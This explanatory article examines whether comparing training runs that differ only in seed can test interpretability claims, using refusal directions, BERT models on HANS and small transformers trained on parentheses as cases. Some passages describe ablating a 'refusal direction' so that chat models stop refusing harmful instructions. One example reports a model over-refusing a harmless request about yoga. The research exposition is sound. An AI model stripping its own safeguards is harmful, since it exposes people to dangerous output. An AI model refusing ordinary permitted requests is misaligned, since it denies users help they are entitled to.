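# Testing interpretability claims by comparing training runs that differ only in their random seed

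## What a comparison across training seeds can test

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network does its task well. The random choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, and a single number, the training seed, determines all of them. A training run is one complete training of a network, and it produces one set of weights. Two runs can use the same data, network design and all other settings, and differ only in the seed. The resulting networks are usually about equally accurate, but they have different weights, give different answers to some inputs, and may differ in their internal organisation.

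Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside networks, have mostly treated differences between seeds as a nuisance, but a smaller group wants to use them. For example, someone might claim that a certain internal structure makes a language model refuse dangerous requests. Ten training runs with different seeds may have the structure to different degrees and refuse at different rates. If the claim is right, one might expect the runs with more of the structure to refuse more often, though it is less clear what such a result would prove.

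### Where randomness enters training

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list five sources of randomness in training. The initial weights are random, and so is the order of the data. Data augmentation alters examples at random, for instance by flipping an image. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step. The fifth source is the hardware and its low-level software, which do some calculations in a varying order to save time, so the rounding differs slightly each time. Setting a seed doesn't control this last source. It can only be switched off, which reduced speed by about 15% in the library they tested.

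Rounding differences can make finished models vary about as much as different initial weights do, because training amplifies small differences. Summers and Dinneen trained an image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, holding the other sources fixed. Whichever source they varied, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.22 and 0.25 percentage points, and two runs disagreed on 10 to 11% of the test images. They then changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer's arithmetic allows. After three passes over the data, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by more than ten percentage points. That gap had nearly closed by the end of training, but when they repeated the experiment with other weights, the finished models varied about as much as they did with any other source of randomness.

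That result comes from long training runs of 500 passes over the data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found that after a single pass, varying only one of initial weights, data order and augmentation gave 25 to 40% less variance than varying all three together. So the variance from each source may add up in short runs but not in long ones. Either way, the spread between runs is a normal property of training. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran each of 186 experiments with 100 seeds and treated a model's performance as a distribution instead of a single number.

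Language models are trained in stages, and each stage has its own seed. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus. Post-training then teaches it to chat, to refuse, or to behave in some other way. The pretraining seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, as in the model suite released in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). The post-training seed controls less, because post-training starts from existing weights. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used it to set only the order of the training examples. They also disabled dropout, so hardware nondeterminism was the only source of variation they couldn't control. They measured its effect by repeating a pretraining run with the same seed.

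Whether dropout plays a part depends on the model's age and on the stage. According to Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, older models such as BERT and GPT-2 used it at a rate of 10%, while developers of large models now leave it out of pretraining, where a model sees each text about once and hardly overfits. Liu and colleagues still switched it on when they fine-tuned their own models on smaller datasets. (A chat model also makes random choices when it writes an answer. Those leave the weights alone, and for a comparison between runs they are just measurement noise.)

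### Attention heads, directions, ablation and steering

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token it carries a long list of numbers, the activation, through a stack of layers. An attention head is a small component of a layer that moves information from one token to another. In the notation of a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the head computes a query vector $q_t$ for the token at position $t$ and a key vector $k_{t'}$ for each token it can look at, and gives the token at $t'$ the weight

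$$A_{t,t'} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_s \exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of these vectors. The weights for one token add up to 1, and the head copies information in proportion to them. Some heads have a recognisable job. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head looks from the second B to the C that followed the first one, which lets the model predict another C. The share of attention a head puts on that C is an example of a structural measure, a number computed from a model's internals.

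An activation with $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. Researchers often find a refusal direction, $r$, in that space by averaging the activations over prompts the model refuses and subtracting the average over prompts it answers. The projection $h \cdot r$ measures how far the activation $h$ of a new prompt lies along this direction. Because $r$ depends on the choice of layer and token position, a model has many candidate directions for the same concept.

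Ablation means disabling or overwriting a part of a trained model to see how the model's behaviour changes. To ablate an attention head, one can replace its output with zeros or with its average output over many inputs. To ablate a direction $r$, one subtracts the component of the activation $h$ along it: $h' = h - \hat{r}(\hat{r} \cdot h)$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. If a behaviour disappears, the part was necessary for it, at least in that model and on those inputs.

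Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activations $h$ while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If a behaviour that was absent before now appears, the direction is sufficient to produce it. Work on circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a computation, uses a stricter test of sufficiency, in which researchers overwrite everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour persists.

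### What "this direction produces refusal" asserts

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they computed candidate directions from harmful and harmless instructions and kept the one that worked best at suppressing refusal when removed and inducing it when added. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing many of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

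Whether a single direction controls refusal is in dispute. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Even if the single-direction claim is true, it says only that changing the direction in a given finished model changes that model's refusals. It doesn't yet imply anything about how two models compare. Both could stop refusing when the direction is ablated, while the one with the weaker direction refuses more often because its later layers might respond to the direction at a lower threshold.

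The claim that runs with more of the structure show more of the behaviour is therefore an additional one, and it needs its own test. A cross-run test uses a run population, which is a set of models trained the same way except for the seed or a few stated settings. It checks whether a structural measure predicts a behavioural measure, such as the refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts, across those models. The advantage of this test is that it holds data and design constant. The 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied differ in size, data and training method, so a correlation among them could have many explanations.

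### Replication, correlation and prediction

People who say that a finding "holds across seeds" may mean any of three things.

A replication test checks whether the structure appears in every run. Van der Wal and colleagues found an example in whole representations. Across 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five model sizes, linguistic information developed in much the same way whatever the seed, except in two outlier runs. Yet the runs gave different answers to multiple-choice questions, with agreement between seeds settling around 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An internal measure can therefore replicate across seeds even when the models' behaviour differs considerably.

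A correlation across runs tests whether runs with more of the structure behave differently. The table below gives invented data for six runs. Each score is the share of a head's attention that goes to a relevant token, and the last column is the refusal rate on a type of harmful request that was absent from training.

| Run | Score of head A | Score of head B | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 52% |
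| 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 74% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 79% |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 88% |

Head A replicates perfectly. It also makes the second test impossible. The correlation coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

and for head A every $x_i - \bar{x}$ is zero, so the formula reads zero divided by zero. A structure that never varies cannot correlate with anything. Head A might nonetheless be indispensable. Perhaps ablating it would end refusal in all six runs. It just cannot explain why run 6 refuses more than run 1. In practice its scores would wobble a little, between 0.89 and 0.91 say, and the coefficient would exist, but it would mostly describe measurement error.

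Head B is the reverse case. It fails replication because it barely exists in run 1, yet its correlation with the refusal rate is 0.98. The two tests are hard to pass together, because replication favours heads that are similar across runs, while a correlation can only be measured if they differ. The behaviour has to vary too. If all six runs had refused 99% of the time, there would have been no differences in refusal rate to predict from head B. This is one reason to measure behaviour out of distribution, on inputs that differ systematically from those in training, because runs that agree on familiar inputs often behave differently on these.

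In their proposed standards for interpretability, Barez and colleagues score stability by averaging the similarity of findings over all pairs of seeds. They score causal validity separately, using ablation and related interventions, but have no separate score for correlation between runs. The seeds in their stability score can also be those of the analysis method rather than the model. For instance, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, twice on the same model. Comparing the results tests the autoencoder method but doesn't show whether another training run of the model would contain the same structure.

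Prediction means using the structure to forecast the behaviour of a run that played no part in finding the pattern. A straight line through the six points for head B gives a refusal rate of about 61% for a seventh run with a score of 0.30. To test the pattern, researchers train the seventh run, measure its score and write down the forecast before counting refusals. New runs are needed because a search through many structures will turn up correlations by luck, most of which new runs expose. A small transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads to try. The chance that an irrelevant head's scores put six runs in exactly the order of their refusal rates is 1 in 720. If the heads were independent of one another, the chance that at least one of the 144 would do so is about 18%.

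Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence that internal changes can give early warning of behaviour is retrospective, because researchers found the measure in the finished model and then traced it back through copies saved earlier in training.

### The case for using the variation

In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023, Naomi Saphra, then a postdoctoral researcher at New York University, argues that much interpretability work assumes that a neat pattern found in a finished model has a purpose. The pattern may instead be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that the model never uses. Saphra compares such assumptions to the old European belief that a nesting bird was honoured to host a cuckoo's egg, which made sense until Darwin asked how the arrangement had evolved. The essay proposes running the same analysis on copies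 of the model saved during training. It mentions seeds only in an example about text classifiers that fall into distinct clusters when trained repeatedly.

In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra calls random variation between runs "a really useful tool". Saphra argues that if a structure and a behaviour correlate across many random initialisations, with everything else controlled, they are probably linked, and that this claim is much stronger than any that one finished model could support. The argument depends on that control. The seed changes every weight at once, so a third factor, or confounder, could drive both the structure and the behaviour.

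The interview's main example of a misleading structure is the selective neuron, a unit in an image classifier that responds to only one class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers kept these neurons from forming during training, even though they look like exactly what a classifier needs. This result is a reason to distrust structures in finished models. But it came from an intervention on training, not a correlation across seeds, so it does little to show that correlations deserve more trust.

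The fullest statement is a position paper by Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. Saphra is a co-author, so these three sources reflect one line of thinking rather than three independent verdicts. Biderman and colleagues point out that a study which averages over seeds chooses to treat whatever is specific to a seed as noise. Sometimes that is the right choice. Individual neurons come and go between training runs and between stages of one run, so "neuron 347 in layer 8" is the wrong level of description for a theory. The structural measure in a cross-run test therefore has to be definable in every run, for example as the highest induction score of any head, wherever that head is.

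In other cases, the variation between runs is itself the evidence. The paper cites an experiment in which attention patterns correlated with behaviour on unfamiliar inputs across 270 small transformers trained on parentheses. It also cites Chen and colleagues, who manipulated when a grammatical structure formed during training and found that the related ability shifted with it. Biderman and colleagues say both studies confirmed a link between mechanism and behaviour. Both did, but Chen and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they manipulated the supposed cause, while the parentheses experiment only observed it. Biderman and colleagues are more careful about prediction. They want theories to make forecasts that can fail, but concede that one can forecast well by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding what drives them.

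### The case for intervening on one model

Many interpretability researchers would answer that the proper test already exists and needs only one model: researchers can remove a direction thought to produce refusal and see whether the model still refuses. This ablation changes the supposed cause directly and leaves the weights alone, whereas a correlation across runs is only an observation, however many runs it includes. Saphra grants the principle in the 2023 essay: "Causal claims require interventions!" Outsiders also rarely get to see more than one training run of a large model, so intervention may be the only test available for the models people actually use.

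The objections to this view concern what an intervention changes. Ablation puts a network into states it never met in training, where it may behave erratically whether or not the ablated part mattered. Saphra's example in the interview is a neuron whose removal ruins a model's French, though the neuron may have little to do with French and instead interact strongly with everything else. Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. If a second pathway can do the same job, ablating the first shows little effect even though the network normally uses it. Barez and colleagues, who rely heavily on interventions, report that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and warn that steering can succeed through pathways the model does not ordinarily use.

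Intervening on training itself would address several of these objections. In the work on induction heads that Barez and colleagues describe, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the induction mechanism could form within a single layer. One-layer models then learned to use earlier context, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. In this kind of comparison between training runs, the experimenter controls the cause, but must know how to switch a structure on or off during training without disturbing much else. Nobody can do this as cleanly for refusal or deception.

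Suppose that ablating a direction ends refusal in all twenty runs, but the direction's strength in each run is unrelated to how often that run refuses. These results are compatible with the view, which a defender of ablation would take, that the direction produces refusal and something else sets the rate. They are also compatible with the reply a defender of cross-run tests would give, that forecasting the refusal rate of a twenty-first run requires knowing what that other factor is.

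## BERT classifiers that agree on test data and differ on new sentences

A cross-run test needs training runs that differ only in their seed but produce models that behave differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed how large such differences can be in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, 100 times. Fine-tuning is a simple form of post-training in which a pretrained model learns one narrow task. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and the post-training seed set only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

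The task was natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The training pairs came from MNLI, a large collection of ordinary English in several genres. Earlier experiments had found variation between runs on artificial tasks, but their training data deliberately left out certain kinds of example, whereas MNLI was not deliberately given such gaps.

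### Near-identical accuracy, different errors

On 9,815 MNLI pairs not used in training, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two runs gave the same answer on 93% of the pairs on average, and 526 pairs were misclassified by every run. Even the small differences in accuracy may come mostly from which examples happened to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* reports 1,000 fine-tunings of the same size of BERT on another task, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points. It estimates that the standard deviation would have been only 0.21 points with unlimited test examples.

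McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a dataset that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. It works well on MNLI, but it fails on a pair like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On word-overlap pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across runs. On the simplest type, where subject and object swap places, it ranged from 0% to 66%. Guessing would score 50%, so the worst runs were systematically wrong and the best did only modestly better than chance.

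Some types of sentence would be little use for a cross-run test because all the runs scored similarly on them. No run scored above 4% on passives such as "The student was stopped by the doctor", which doesn't imply "The student stopped the doctor". Every run scored at least 93% on sentences where the shortcut gives the right answer.

McCoy and colleagues thought the shape of the loss surface was the likely cause of these differences. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it is low when the model gives high probability to the right answers. Many different settings of the weights may give a similarly low loss, and the seed would then determine which of them a run reaches. This explanation was a conjecture, since they had measured only the models' behaviour.

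### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) attribute such results to underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models may still differ on other data, and the usual evaluation would not reveal the difference.

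They contrast this with a more familiar kind of failure. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink did predict cancer in the training data, so one would expect every run to learn it and to fail in the same way once the ink is gone. In an underspecified problem, the data doesn't favour the shortcut over the better solution, and arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one a run learns. A wide spread between runs is therefore a symptom of underspecification. By this criterion, the swapped subjects and objects in HANS look like a case of underspecification, while the passives look more like the skin-cancer case.

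D'Amour and colleagues found that models in several fields performed similarly on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, which each probe one property of a model. The accuracy of 50 image classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones. Ten models that diagnose eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera not used in training.

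For language, they pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each model on MNLI 20 times. MNLI accuracy again stayed within about one point, from 83.4% to 84.4%. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.27), so picking the run with the best test score would be a poor way to avoid the shortcut. Fine-tunings of the same pretrained model also tended to resemble one another, so the pretraining seed matters too.

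The stress tests also mostly correlated weakly with each other. For example, a run that resisted the word-overlap shortcut was not reliably better at numerical reasoning. This makes it harder to find a single structural measure of "good generalisation", since a measure that predicts one behaviour might not predict another.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 BERT models with different pretraining seeds, along with 28 copies from earlier in training for each of five runs. As an example, they studied gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to, measuring how closely each model's preferences across 60 occupations followed the actual gender balance of those occupations in the United States. Accuracy on the task was around 63% whatever the seed, but the correlation with the employment figures ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. To check where the variation came from,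 they trained five classifiers on top of each pretrained model and found that the pretraining seed contributed substantially.

Sellam and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by training every model further on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Individual models then ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the range before the treatment. A researcher who compared one treated model with one untreated model from a different seed could therefore have concluded that the treatment increased the bias. They avoided this problem by comparing each model with its own earlier version, and released a statistical procedure for such comparisons, the Multi-Bootstrap.

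### Linear connectivity between runs

The 100 models of McCoy and colleagues are public, which let other researchers ask whether anything inside them predicts the spread on HANS. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for an answer in the loss surface. Their method starts with two finished models, whose weights form two long lists of numbers, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. Mixing the lists in some proportion $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives the weights of a new model,

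$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B.$$

No one has trained this model, but it runs like any other. Juneja and colleagues moved $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth and computed the loss $L$ of each mixture on 512 MNLI examples. If the loss stays low all the way, the two models are linearly connected and can be thought of as lying in the same basin of the loss surface. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier is the largest rise above a straight line between the two models' own losses:

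$$BH(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_\alpha \left[L(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\right]$$

The barrier height can be zero even when the loss has a hump along the path between two models. Suppose both models have a loss of 0.45, and along the path the loss falls to 0.35, climbs to 0.44 and falls to 0.35 again before returning to 0.45. The loss never exceeds 0.45, so the barrier height is zero. Juneja and colleagues therefore computed the barrier height for every stretch of the path and took the largest, which they call the convexity gap. In this example, the gap is 0.09.

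Mixing two models' weights makes sense only if weights in the same position do similar jobs in both models. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes linear connectivity as common when the models share the early part of their training or when someone has reordered the neurons of one to match the other. The 100 BERT models share all of their pretraining. Juneja and colleagues also ran a matching algorithm on their models, and it left the neurons where they were, so mismatched neurons probably don't explain the barriers.

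Clustering the 100 models by their convexity gaps gave one cluster of 88 and another of 12. Barriers were low within each cluster and higher between them. The loss was computed only on ordinary MNLI examples, so the clustering used no information about HANS. On the HANS word-overlap pairs that defeat the shortcut, average accuracy was 30% in the large cluster and 10% in the small one. But models in the small cluster tended to do better on a different set of HANS pairs, on which a shortcut based on grammatical phrases fails. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the large cluster had learned something about syntax, including a misleading rule, while the small cluster treated sentences more like unordered bags of words.

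Splitting the runs by connectivity picks out a group of especially poor models but leaves most of the spread in HANS accuracy unexplained. The published means and standard deviations imply that cluster membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance between runs, and the standard deviation within the large cluster was still 11 percentage points. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later overstated the link by describing a split by connectivity as essentially equivalent to a split by HANS accuracy.

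Slow training can't fully explain the weaker cluster. In her essay in The Gradient, Saphra, one of Juneja's co-authors, recalls the worry that this cluster might just contain slow runs that would join the better cluster if training continued. This was plausible, because *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) found that models' reliance on the word-overlap shortcut usually fell gradually over the course of fine-tuning. Juneja and colleagues checked copies saved during training on a second task, recognising duplicate questions. Some models near the border did move to the better cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it.

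Several of their other results weaken the link between basins and behaviour:

- The clusters differ in ordinary MNLI accuracy too, 84.4% against 83.9%. Relative to the spread within the large cluster, this gap is bigger than the one on HANS. General quality could therefore be a confounder, although the two clusters overlap less on HANS than on MNLI.
- Plain distance between the two lists of weights also predicted behaviour very well, so the barriers may not be what matters.
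- On duplicate questions, the clusters' average scores on the harder test set were only about one point apart (43.6 and 42.4 out of 100).
- RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters.

When Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier on top first and the rest of the network afterwards, the barriers became much smaller, but the distribution of HANS scores shifted only slightly. If the barriers caused the differences in behaviour, one would expect shrinking them to have a larger effect.

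### Scoring measures of similarity by behaviour

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compared activations instead of weights. Researchers had proposed many measures of how similar two networks' internal representations are, and these often gave conflicting results. To decide which to trust, Ding and colleagues proposed that a good measure should be sensitive to differences that affect behaviour and not to those that don't.

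For each layer, they recorded the activations of all neurons on the same set of sentences, which gives one table of numbers per model. They compared three main ways to compute a distance between two such tables, $A$ and $B$:

- Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over, $\min_R \lVert B - RA \rVert^2$, where $R$ can be any rotation or reflection.
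- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether sentences that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.
- Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) looks for pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the activations rise and fall together.

Two of these measures, PWCCA and CKA, failed simple checks. PWCCA was too sensitive to the seed. It placed the seventh layers of two BERT models with different pretraining seeds further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA was not sensitive enough to deleted information. Ding and colleagues deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which activations varied least. The change measured by CKA exceeded the usual difference between seeds only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicted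 a sentence's sentiment from that layer had fallen from 80% to 63%.

The first of these checks assumes that a difference in seed is unimportant, but the results on HANS contradict this. So Ding and colleagues also tested the measures against behaviour. They computed each run's distance from the run with the highest accuracy on a stress test, and checked whether more distant runs had lower accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over layers. A measure that tracked this one behaviour perfectly would score 1.

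| Runs | Stress test | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fine-tunings of one BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | HANS word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 100 smaller BERTs, 10 pretraining seeds × 10 post-training seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| The same 100 smaller BERTs | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 100 image classifiers | 19 kinds of image corruption | 0.06 | 0.06 | not computed |

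The measures succeeded in the first row, where distances between activations tracked errors on HANS even though the activations came from ordinary MNLI sentences. The correlations were strongest in the middle layers, at about 0.65 for all three measures in layer 7. In the last layer, the correlation for CKA dropped to 0.19, while the one for PWCCA was still 0.57.

All the measures failed or nearly failed on the other three rows. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less in these populations than on HANS, or that variation from pretraining and post-training is hard to handle together. The second explanation can't apply to the image classifiers, which have only one training seed each. The measures may also have done poorly because a distance between whole layers adds up every difference between two models, most of which may have nothing to do with antonyms or numbers.

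Even the success on HANS is not strictly a prediction, because choosing the reference run required knowing which of the 100 models did best on HANS. Someone with a new set of models and no HANS scores would not know which one to measure from.

Ding and colleagues also proposed using such populations more generally to audit the interpretability tools that people use to audit models. They call this a "counter-audit", and it relies on knowing how the models differ in behaviour. *ReSi* (2024), a later and broader benchmark, keeps the comparison with model outputs and adds a second test, in which researchers build groups of models to be different and check whether a measure can tell the groups apart.

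### Which part of the network?

These experiments showed that a network's weights, and its activations on familiar sentences, carry some information about how it will handle unfamiliar ones. They did not test any specific mechanism. A convexity gap depends on every weight in two models, and a Procrustes distance depends on every neuron in a layer, so neither measure reveals which part of the network applies or overrides the word-overlap shortcut.

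*The Heuristic Core* (2024) used ablation to identify which parts of the model mattered. In a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, disabling a single attention head in layer 4 cut performance on sentences with swapped subjects and objects by more than 40%, and disabling three heads together did more damage than expected from their separate effects. The paper interprets these heads as computing simple shortcut features that other heads use to handle harder sentences. Several of the same heads also mattered in a BERT fine-tuned on duplicate questions, so they may already have detected word overlap before fine-tuning.

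If so, all 100 runs by McCoy and colleagues would have inherited these heads from the same pretrained model. Like head A in the table of invented refusal rates, the heads might explain none of the difference between a run that scores 0% and one that scores 66%. To find out, someone would have to measure the heads in each of the 100 models and compare the results with the models' HANS scores.

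## 270 small transformers trained on parentheses

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, again including Saphra, made this kind of comparison on a much simpler task in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, looked for a particular kind of attention head in each, and checked whether models that had it treated unfamiliar strings differently. A 2026 revision added forecasts for held-out models and a second task, in English.

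### Two rules that fit the same training data

A string follows the equal-count rule if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. It follows the nesting rule if every closing parenthesis also has an earlier opening one to match. Let the depth $d(j)$ be the number of opening parentheses minus the number of closing ones among the first $j$ tokens. For a string of $n$ tokens, the equal-count rule requires $d(n) = 0$, and the nesting rule also requires $d(j) \geq 0$ at every position $j$.

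| String | Equal counts? | Nested? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()(())` | yes | yes | training, labelled true |
| `())))(` | no | no | training, labelled false |
| `())(()` | yes | no | test only |

Every training string was of one of the first two types, so either rule classifies all of them correctly. Strings like the one in the last row show which rule a model learned. That string has three opening and three closing parentheses, but its third token is a closing parenthesis with no open parenthesis to match. A model that counts will classify it as true, and a model that checks nesting will classify it as false. Li and colleagues tested every model on 1,000 of these conflict strings and defined accuracy by the nesting rule, so a model scores 100% if all its answers match the nesting rule and 0% if they all match the counting rule.

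Li and colleagues trained models with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They used three strengths of weight decay (0, 0.001 and 0.01), a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training. For each of the 18 resulting settings, they trained 15 models by combining five seeds for the initial weights with three for the order of the data. The largest models had about 153,000 weights. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of the same type as those used in training.

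The models diverged on the conflict strings. Of the 270, 66 scored exactly 0%, and 61 of these had a single layer. Another 28 scored at least 90%, all with two or three layers, but only three of these followed the nesting rule without exception. Even with the same settings, changing only the seed for the initial weights, or only the seed for the data order, often moved accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90.

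Another 18 models called a conflict string true if it began with an opening parenthesis and false otherwise, which gave them an accuracy of about 55%. They can't have relied on this shortcut for ordinary strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the false ones. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay, and many other one-layer models seemed to pass through a similar phase early in training. Li and colleagues suspect the behaviour comes from a vestigial circuit that the model learns to suppress on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. If they are right, a circuit with no detectable effect on ordinary test data can still determine what a model does on other data.

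### Heads that track depth

The models give their answer at a special token that marks the end of the string, so Li and colleagues measured each head's attention from that token to every parenthesis. In the conflict string `())()(`, the depths are 1, 0, −1, 0, −1 and 0, so the third and fifth tokens violate the nesting rule. A head tracks depth on this string if both violating tokens get more attention than any of the other four, or both get less. A hierarchical head separates violating from non-violating tokens in this way on at least 80% of the strings that contain both.

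Nearly all hierarchical heads fell into two types. Violation-detecting heads consistently attend more to the violating tokens. Sign-matching heads attend more to violating tokens if the string's final depth is negative, and more to the other tokens otherwise. Li and colleagues first classified heads on strings of the training type. Of the models with at least one hierarchical head on these strings, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads, and 8% had both.

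On conflict strings, 23% of the hierarchical heads no longer met the definition of hierarchical, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads became violation detectors. The training data may explain the second change. A training string with a violating token always has unequal counts, so it never ends at depth zero, whereas every conflict string does. Training therefore didn't determine how a sign-matching head should respond to a string that contains a violation and ends at depth zero.

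### Forecasting the rule from familiar strings

Models with a hierarchical head on familiar strings were much more likely to follow the nesting rule on conflict strings. Li and colleagues used the presence of such a head to predict that a model would score above 50%. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head did. The heads were present in 68% of the models that scored above 50%, so about a third of those models had no head that met the definition.

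The 96% is less impressive than it looks because many of these models would have passed anyway, including every two-layer model with the strongest weight decay. The cutoff is also lenient, since a model can score 60% without learning a rule.

Differences in settings are a more serious problem. One-layer models never have hierarchical heads and never learn to nest, so pooling all 270 models would produce a correlation even if the heads were irrelevant. Li and colleagues therefore examined two-layer and three-layer models separately, and the association held in both groups. They also compared models with the same depth and weight decay. In every such group where accuracy ranged from below 50% to above it, the median model without a hierarchical head scored no better than the bottom quarter of the models with one.

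The revised paper compares three sources of information for forecasting which models held out of the analysis are nesting models. The first is whether the model has a hierarchical head. The second is a set of five simple attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, fed to a standard classifier. The third is the model's settings alone. The table shows the AUROC for each, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model. Guessing scores 0.5.

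| Information used | Random held-out models | Models from a held-out setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For the middle column, Li and colleagues fitted the forecasts to 150 randomly chosen models and tested them on the other 120. Forecasts based on a model's depth and weight decay worked better than those based on its internals. The one-layer models are easy to predict, which also raises the scores in this column.

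The last column is closer to what a cross-run test needs. For this column, they held out all 30 models that shared one combination of depth and weight decay. They could score only combinations with both nesting and non-nesting models, which left the six with two or three layers. Models within a combination differ only in their seeds and in the number of heads per layer, and the number of heads had no significant effect on which rule a model learned. So 0.73 roughly measures how well a hierarchical head predicts differences caused by the seed. That is clearly better than chance but far from reliable for any single model.

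The five attention statistics did slightly better than the heads in both columns, and computing them requires no knowledge of nesting. The successful forecasts are therefore only weak evidence for the specific explanation based on depth-tracking heads. They are better evidence that attention on familiar strings contains some information about the rule a model will apply to unfamiliar ones.

### Ablation reverses the sign

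If hierarchical heads produce nesting, ablating them should make models nest less. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head in a model to spread its attention equally over all earlier tokens. They ablated every head because models have different numbers of hierarchical heads, and ablating only those would have changed some models more than others. A transformer can in principle check nesting with uniform attention, so the ablation doesn't make the task impossible.

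Models with violation-detecting heads got worse at nesting, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads got better. Across the population, both types of head had about the same positive correlation with the nesting rule, yet the violation detectors appeared to support the rule and the sign-matching heads seemed to interfere with it. A head that interferes with the rule can still correlate with it if models with that head also tend to have something else that outweighs its effect.

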